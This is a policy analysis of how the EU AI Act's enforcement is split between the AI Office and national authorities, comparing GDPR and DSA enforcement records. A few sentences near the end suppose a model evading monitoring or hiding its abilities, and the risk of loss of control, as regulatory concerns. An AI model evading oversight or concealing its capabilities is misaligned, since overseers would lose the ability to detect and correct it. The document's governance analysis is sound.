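On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed that the AI Office alone should supervise same-provider systems and AI systems in very large platforms and search engines. It said central oversight would reduce fragmentation. The only same-provider systems its draft excluded were those related to the products in Annex I. The Commission also wanted to define the Office's powers and fines itself in an implementing act, a secondary rule it adopts under the scrutiny of a committee of national representatives.

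The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) responded in January with *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They accept that centralisation would benefit the supervision of these systems, but object to the effect of giving the Office exclusive competence. If the Office had not acted, or did not want to, national authorities might be unable to start a case themselves, and a general duty to cooperate might not solve this. They also asked for a clearer definition of the models that would trigger the Office's competence. They are not neutral, since some data protection authorities also enforce parts of the AI Act, but the gap they identified is real.

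The member states accepted exclusivity but asked for more exceptions. The 12 February draft of the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added an exception for critical infrastructure. By 13 March, when the governments agreed their negotiating position, they had also added exceptions for the administration of justice and for systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. Governments run or closely supervise most of these areas, so they probably wanted to keep control as well as use existing expertise.

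Parliament's position, adopted on 25 March, was that the AI Office should have non-exclusive powers over much the same systems. For AI in very large platforms and search engines, the authority in the company's home country could act if the Commission had not opened proceedings for the same infringement. The Digital Services Act (DSA) has a very similar rule for many of its duties.

A later note from the Council of the European Union, dated 17 April, sets the three positions side by side. The table compares them with the final law.

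| | Commission, November 2025 | Parliament, March 2026 | Council, March 2026 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office's competence | Exclusive | Not exclusive | Exclusive | Exclusive |
| Model and system from different companies in one group | Not mentioned | Included | Included | Included |
| Exceptions to the same-provider rule | Products | Products and critical infrastructure | Products, critical infrastructure, justice, and systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions | Largely as the Council wanted |
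| Deployers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Only if they are also the provider or belong to its undertaking | As the Council wanted |
| If the AI Office does not act | No rule | National authorities can act | National authorities can ask the Office to assess the case | They can ask, and the Office must answer a formal request within four months |
| Source of the Office's detailed powers | Implementing act | Implementing act | The Act itself | The Act itself |

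By 17 April, Parliament and the Council differed on the AI Office's competence only over whether it should be exclusive. The Council presidency put "exclusively" in square brackets and asked the governments whether they could accept Parliament's version. It warned that doing so would require more work on how national and EU action would fit together.

The deal negotiators reached on 7 May kept the Office's competence exclusive. The April compromise had let a national authority ask the Office to assess a case but set no deadline for the answer. The final law added the four-month deadline. The timing suggests that negotiators offered the deadline as a substitute for giving national authorities the right to act.

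The Council therefore got most of what it wanted. Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). It voted on 16 June, and the Council voted on 29 June (Council of the European Union, 2026).

Under a recital in the European Union's amending regulation, the Commission should give the AI Office adequate money and enough permanent staff with technical expertise. This is "without prejudice" to the EU's budget negotiations, so the recital does not guarantee any particular sum.

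### Arguments for more centralisation

Lawmakers could go further and give the AI Office authority over every high-risk system built on a general-purpose model, whoever developed the model. The independent software firm that sells the hiring tool would then answer to the Office, while national authorities would still supervise its customers.

One argument for moving more enforcement to the AI Office is that expertise is scarce. The Office can question a model's developer directly about a fault, without the 30-day wait that a national authority may face. A single team would also see when the same fault appears in ten different tools, while ten national authorities might each treat it as an isolated problem.

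But centralisation would also give the Office a lot of work that doesn't need model specialists. Suppose there were 1,000 such tools, and checking each one took two people three weeks. Checking them all once would occupy about 130 people for a year, nearly twice as many as the Office's two enforcement units employ. Those units already have to supervise the most advanced models. Sharing experts with national authorities would solve part of the problem without sending every case to Brussels.

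Another argument is that companies would get one reading of the law, so a firm that sells its tool in 27 countries would not face opposite findings about the same screen. Marcelin reports that researchers see a risk of uneven enforcement because the Act still leaves most enforcement to national authorities.

However, a single enforcer can be consistently wrong. If the Office accepted a weak form of human oversight, that reading would apply to every provider it supervises until the Office or a court corrected it. With several authorities, a stricter one can expose the weakness by testing the tool, but companies may have to deal with contradictory decisions for years.

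A third argument for moving more enforcement to the AI Office is company size. Christoph estimates that the maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet. A company facing a fine that large can afford a long court case, and a small national authority may hesitate to start one.

The Omnibus has already addressed much of this concern, because Google's products built on its own models now fall mostly under the AI Office. But it left a gap for large companies that build on another company's model. Microsoft, for example, has built much of its Copilot office assistant on OpenAI's models. A high-risk system that Microsoft built on them would normally fall under national authorities, while a ten-person start-up building on its own small model would fall under the AI Office.

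A rule based on how many people a system affects would fit the argument about size better than the present rule does. Lawmakers could put the Office in charge of any high-risk system that affects more than, say, ten million people in the EU, and return the start-up to its national authority. They would need a reliable way to count those people, and counting is harder for a hiring tool than for a website with user accounts.

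### Arguments for national enforcement

The case for local enforcement is strongest for deployers. To judge whether recruiters have the time and authority to overrule a tool, an inspector has to visit their office, speak their language and understand the local labour market. A Brussels team could do this for a few large employers, but covering ordinary ones would require inspectors across the EU, which would duplicate the national authorities.

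National authorities also know particular sectors. A bank supervisor who already examines lending decisions can notice that loan officers accept every score the AI system produces because their managers penalise delays. This knowledge helps less in finding a hidden fault in the model, so it is a stronger argument for dividing the work between the AI Office and national authorities than for leaving everything to member states.

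The argument about independence concerns the Commission's other tasks, which include promoting AI in Europe and negotiating trade agreements with the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. The AI Office itself both enforces the Act and supports innovation, and it reported on both at a meeting of the Act's advisory forum on 16 November, according to Uuk. Parliament's negotiating position would have made this combination explicit by requiring the Office to promote innovation and competitiveness as well as fundamental rights when it enforces the Act.

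Washington has already put pressure on the EU over its technology rules. In December 2025, after the Commission fined X under the DSA, the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had helped create that law, from entering the country. Uuk reports that Virkkunen has acknowledged American opposition to international AI rules but said the EU will keep enforcing its own. The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic are some evidence that it means this, although questions carry much less political risk than a fine or a recall.

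National authorities face similar pressures, because a government may want to attract an AI company's European headquarters or protect a national champion. The Act requires the authorities to act independently and impartially, but Ireland has made its enterprise minister the single point of contact, which suggests little distance from economic policy.

The better argument for national powers is that with many authorities, if one gives in to a company or its government, another can still investigate the same tool. Giving the AI Office exclusive competence over systems whose provider also developed the underlying model removes that protection for those systems.

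### The GDPR's lead authorities

Advocates of central enforcement often point to the GDPR, which national authorities enforce. Christoph contrasts the Commission's direct powers over models with this system, in which fragmentation has slowed enforcement and some authorities are short of resources.

Under the GDPR, a company that operates in several EU countries normally deals with one lead authority, in the country where it has its main EU establishment. For Meta and many other American companies, this is the Irish Data Protection Commission. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the authorities cannot agree, the EDPB settles the dispute with a binding decision.

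Four Irish cases that went to the EDPB show how long this can take and how much the result can change:

| Case | Start | Final decision | Time | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late notice of a data breach | January 2019 | December 2020 | 23 months | Less than €300,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, information for users | December 2018 | August 2021 | 32 months | €30–50 million | €225 million |
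| Facebook and Instagram, data for personalised advertising | May 2018 (complaints) | December 2022 | 55 months | Less than €60 million | €390 million |
| Facebook, data transfers to the United States | August 2020 | May 2023 | 33 months | None | €1.2 billion |

Most cross-border cases never reach the dispute procedure, so these cases are not typical. But they show that a lead authority can be slow and lenient by its peers' standards, and that a collective body can correct it. In the advertising cases, the EDPB also ordered the Irish authority to open a wider investigation into Meta. The authority challenged this in the EU's General Court and lost in January 2025.

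The EU has since tried to reduce the delays. A regulation adopted in November 2025 normally gives the lead authority 15 months to produce a draft decision, or up to 27 months in complex cases. It applies from April 2027, so it is too early to know whether it works. Even 27 months is about half the time the advertising cases took, although that limit does not include the whole dispute procedure.

The comparison with the AI Act supports centralisation less than it first appears to, because the Act has no lead authority for the independent firm's hiring tool. Spanish inspectors can act against the tool in Spain even if the firm is based in Ireland and the Irish authority does nothing. Conflicting decisions are therefore a more likely problem than a queue at one authority.

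A backlog is more likely at the AI Office, which alone supervises the leading developers' models and many of their products. The AI Board cannot overrule the Office or order it to investigate, so in this respect its position is stronger than the Irish authority's ever was. But the Office may have less reason to be lenient, because the EU as a whole, unlike Ireland, does not depend on a few American companies for a large share of its corporate tax revenue.

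### The Commission as enforcer of the Digital Services Act

The DSA offers a more direct test of the Commission as an enforcer. The Commission is solely responsible for enforcing the duties that apply only to very large platforms and search engines, including the duty to manage systemic risks. It also supervises how these companies meet their other duties.

The Commission opened its first DSA proceedings, against X, on 18 December 2023 and sent preliminary findings in July 2024. On 5 December 2025 it issued the first DSA fine, €120 million, for X's misleading blue check marks, poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The case had taken just under two years, and the Commission had still not decided the parts about illegal content and manipulation.

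That is about as long as the Irish authority needed for the Twitter breach, a much smaller case against the same company. The comparison is rough, since the Commission was applying a new law to several complicated practices. But it does little to support the claim that central enforcement is inherently faster.

Some DSA cases ended sooner, without a fine. In April 2024, the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards programme. TikTok withdrew the programme from the EU and promised not to bring it back. The Commission made that promise binding 105 days after opening the case. A case against the online marketplace AliExpress took about 15 months from opening to binding commitments.

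Supervising models resembles enforcing the DSA quite closely. The Commission again deals with a small number of global companies, examines their own assessments of systemic risk and can accept binding commitments. However, Christoph notes that the DSA team was larger and had years of experience from competition law, so the AI Office may need longer for its first contested case.

If the Office opened proceedings against a model developer in January 2027 and they took as long as the case against X, the first fine would come in December 2028. By then the developer might have replaced the model several times. Commitments and interim measures could matter more than the eventual fine in cases involving loss of control. But complying with them could be harder than it was for TikTok, which could switch off a rewards programme in a day, because a developer may not know how to stop its model from evading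 monitoring.

The DSA is a reasonable model for supervising providers, but a poor one for supervising how deployers carry out human oversight. An official in Brussels can examine a platform's advertising archive, which is the same in every country, but the quality of oversight at an employer depends on its staff, workload and managers.

The DSA also shows that central enforcement can leave room for national action. The authority in a platform's home country may enforce duties that are not exclusive to the Commission, unless the Commission has opened proceedings for the same infringement. In November 2025, Ireland's media regulator used this power to start investigating how X handles user complaints, while the Commission was already investigating X over other matters.

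### An independent agency or a shared model

An EU agency for AI would bring expertise together without leaving enforcement inside the Commission. In 2024, Novelli and colleagues compared this option with two others: keeping the work in a Commission department, or combining such a department with one or more arm's-length agencies. They preferred the combination, which they thought would balance the strengths and weaknesses of the other two.

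The EU has not adopted it, as no agency shares supervision of models with the AI Office. For Germany, Novelli and colleagues thought the most promising arrangement was a temporary or permanent competence centre inside an existing regulator, and they suggested the financial supervisor or the Federal Network Agency. Germany's draft law comes close to this, with a coordination and competence centre at the Network Agency. Spain instead created a new agency, an option that Novelli and colleagues criticised as slow to set up and potentially remote from individual sectors. Italy and Ireland relied on existing bodies.

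An agency would probably be less independent than its supporters hope. Novelli and colleagues cite research showing that most EU agencies keep close ties to the Commission department responsible for their field. The Court of Justice also interprets the EU treaties as limiting how much discretion lawmakers can give an agency. Deciding whether the risk of losing control of a model is acceptable involves a lot of discretion, so a developer would almost certainly challenge the agency's first major decision.

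The EU has nevertheless created a comparable body for money laundering. From 2028, the authority, based in Frankfurt, will directly supervise about 40 high-risk financial groups, while national supervisors remain responsible for the rest. This suggests that an AI agency is legally possible if the law defines its powers carefully. But setting one up would take years, and moving the AI Office's few model specialists to it would disrupt their work just as enforcement is beginning.

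A smaller reform would revive Parliament's idea and define more precisely when national authorities may act. Suppose the AI Office supervises a model company's hiring tool, and a Spanish authority sends the Office evidence that recruiters cannot reverse the tool's rejections. If the Office declined the case for lack of staff or missed the four-month deadline, the Spanish authority could take measures against the tool in Spain, but it would have to stop if the Office opened proceedings.

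The Office should still be able to close a case by deciding that the tool complies with the law. Otherwise, a company could be cleared by the Office and then have to defend the same tool in several countries. The reform would also need to prevent two fines for the same conduct. These rules are not especially hard to write, since the DSA already provides a model for part of them.

The same right would make less sense for models. A national authority would rarely have the staff or access to test whether a model hides its abilities, and a ban in one country would do little about a model that can act across borders. For loss of control, it would be more useful to let the AI Board require the Commission to evaluate a model when a large majority of member states ask for it. This would ensure that widely shared concerns are tested, while the Commission would still decide what the results mean.

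For deployers, better coordination would achieve more than transferring powers to the AI Office. Novelli and colleagues expect growing administrative capacity at EU level to bring national administrations closer to the EU's, partly because the same officials work in both national bodies and EU networks. The AI Office could encourage this by sharing test methods and lending experts, even if national authorities still made every decision about an employer.

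The next formal occasion to reconsider the division is an evaluation that Article 112 of the 2024 Act requires by 2 August 2028. The Commission must assess whether the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has sufficient powers and resources, and whether it needs more. By then, the oversight duties will have applied to hiring tools for only eight months.
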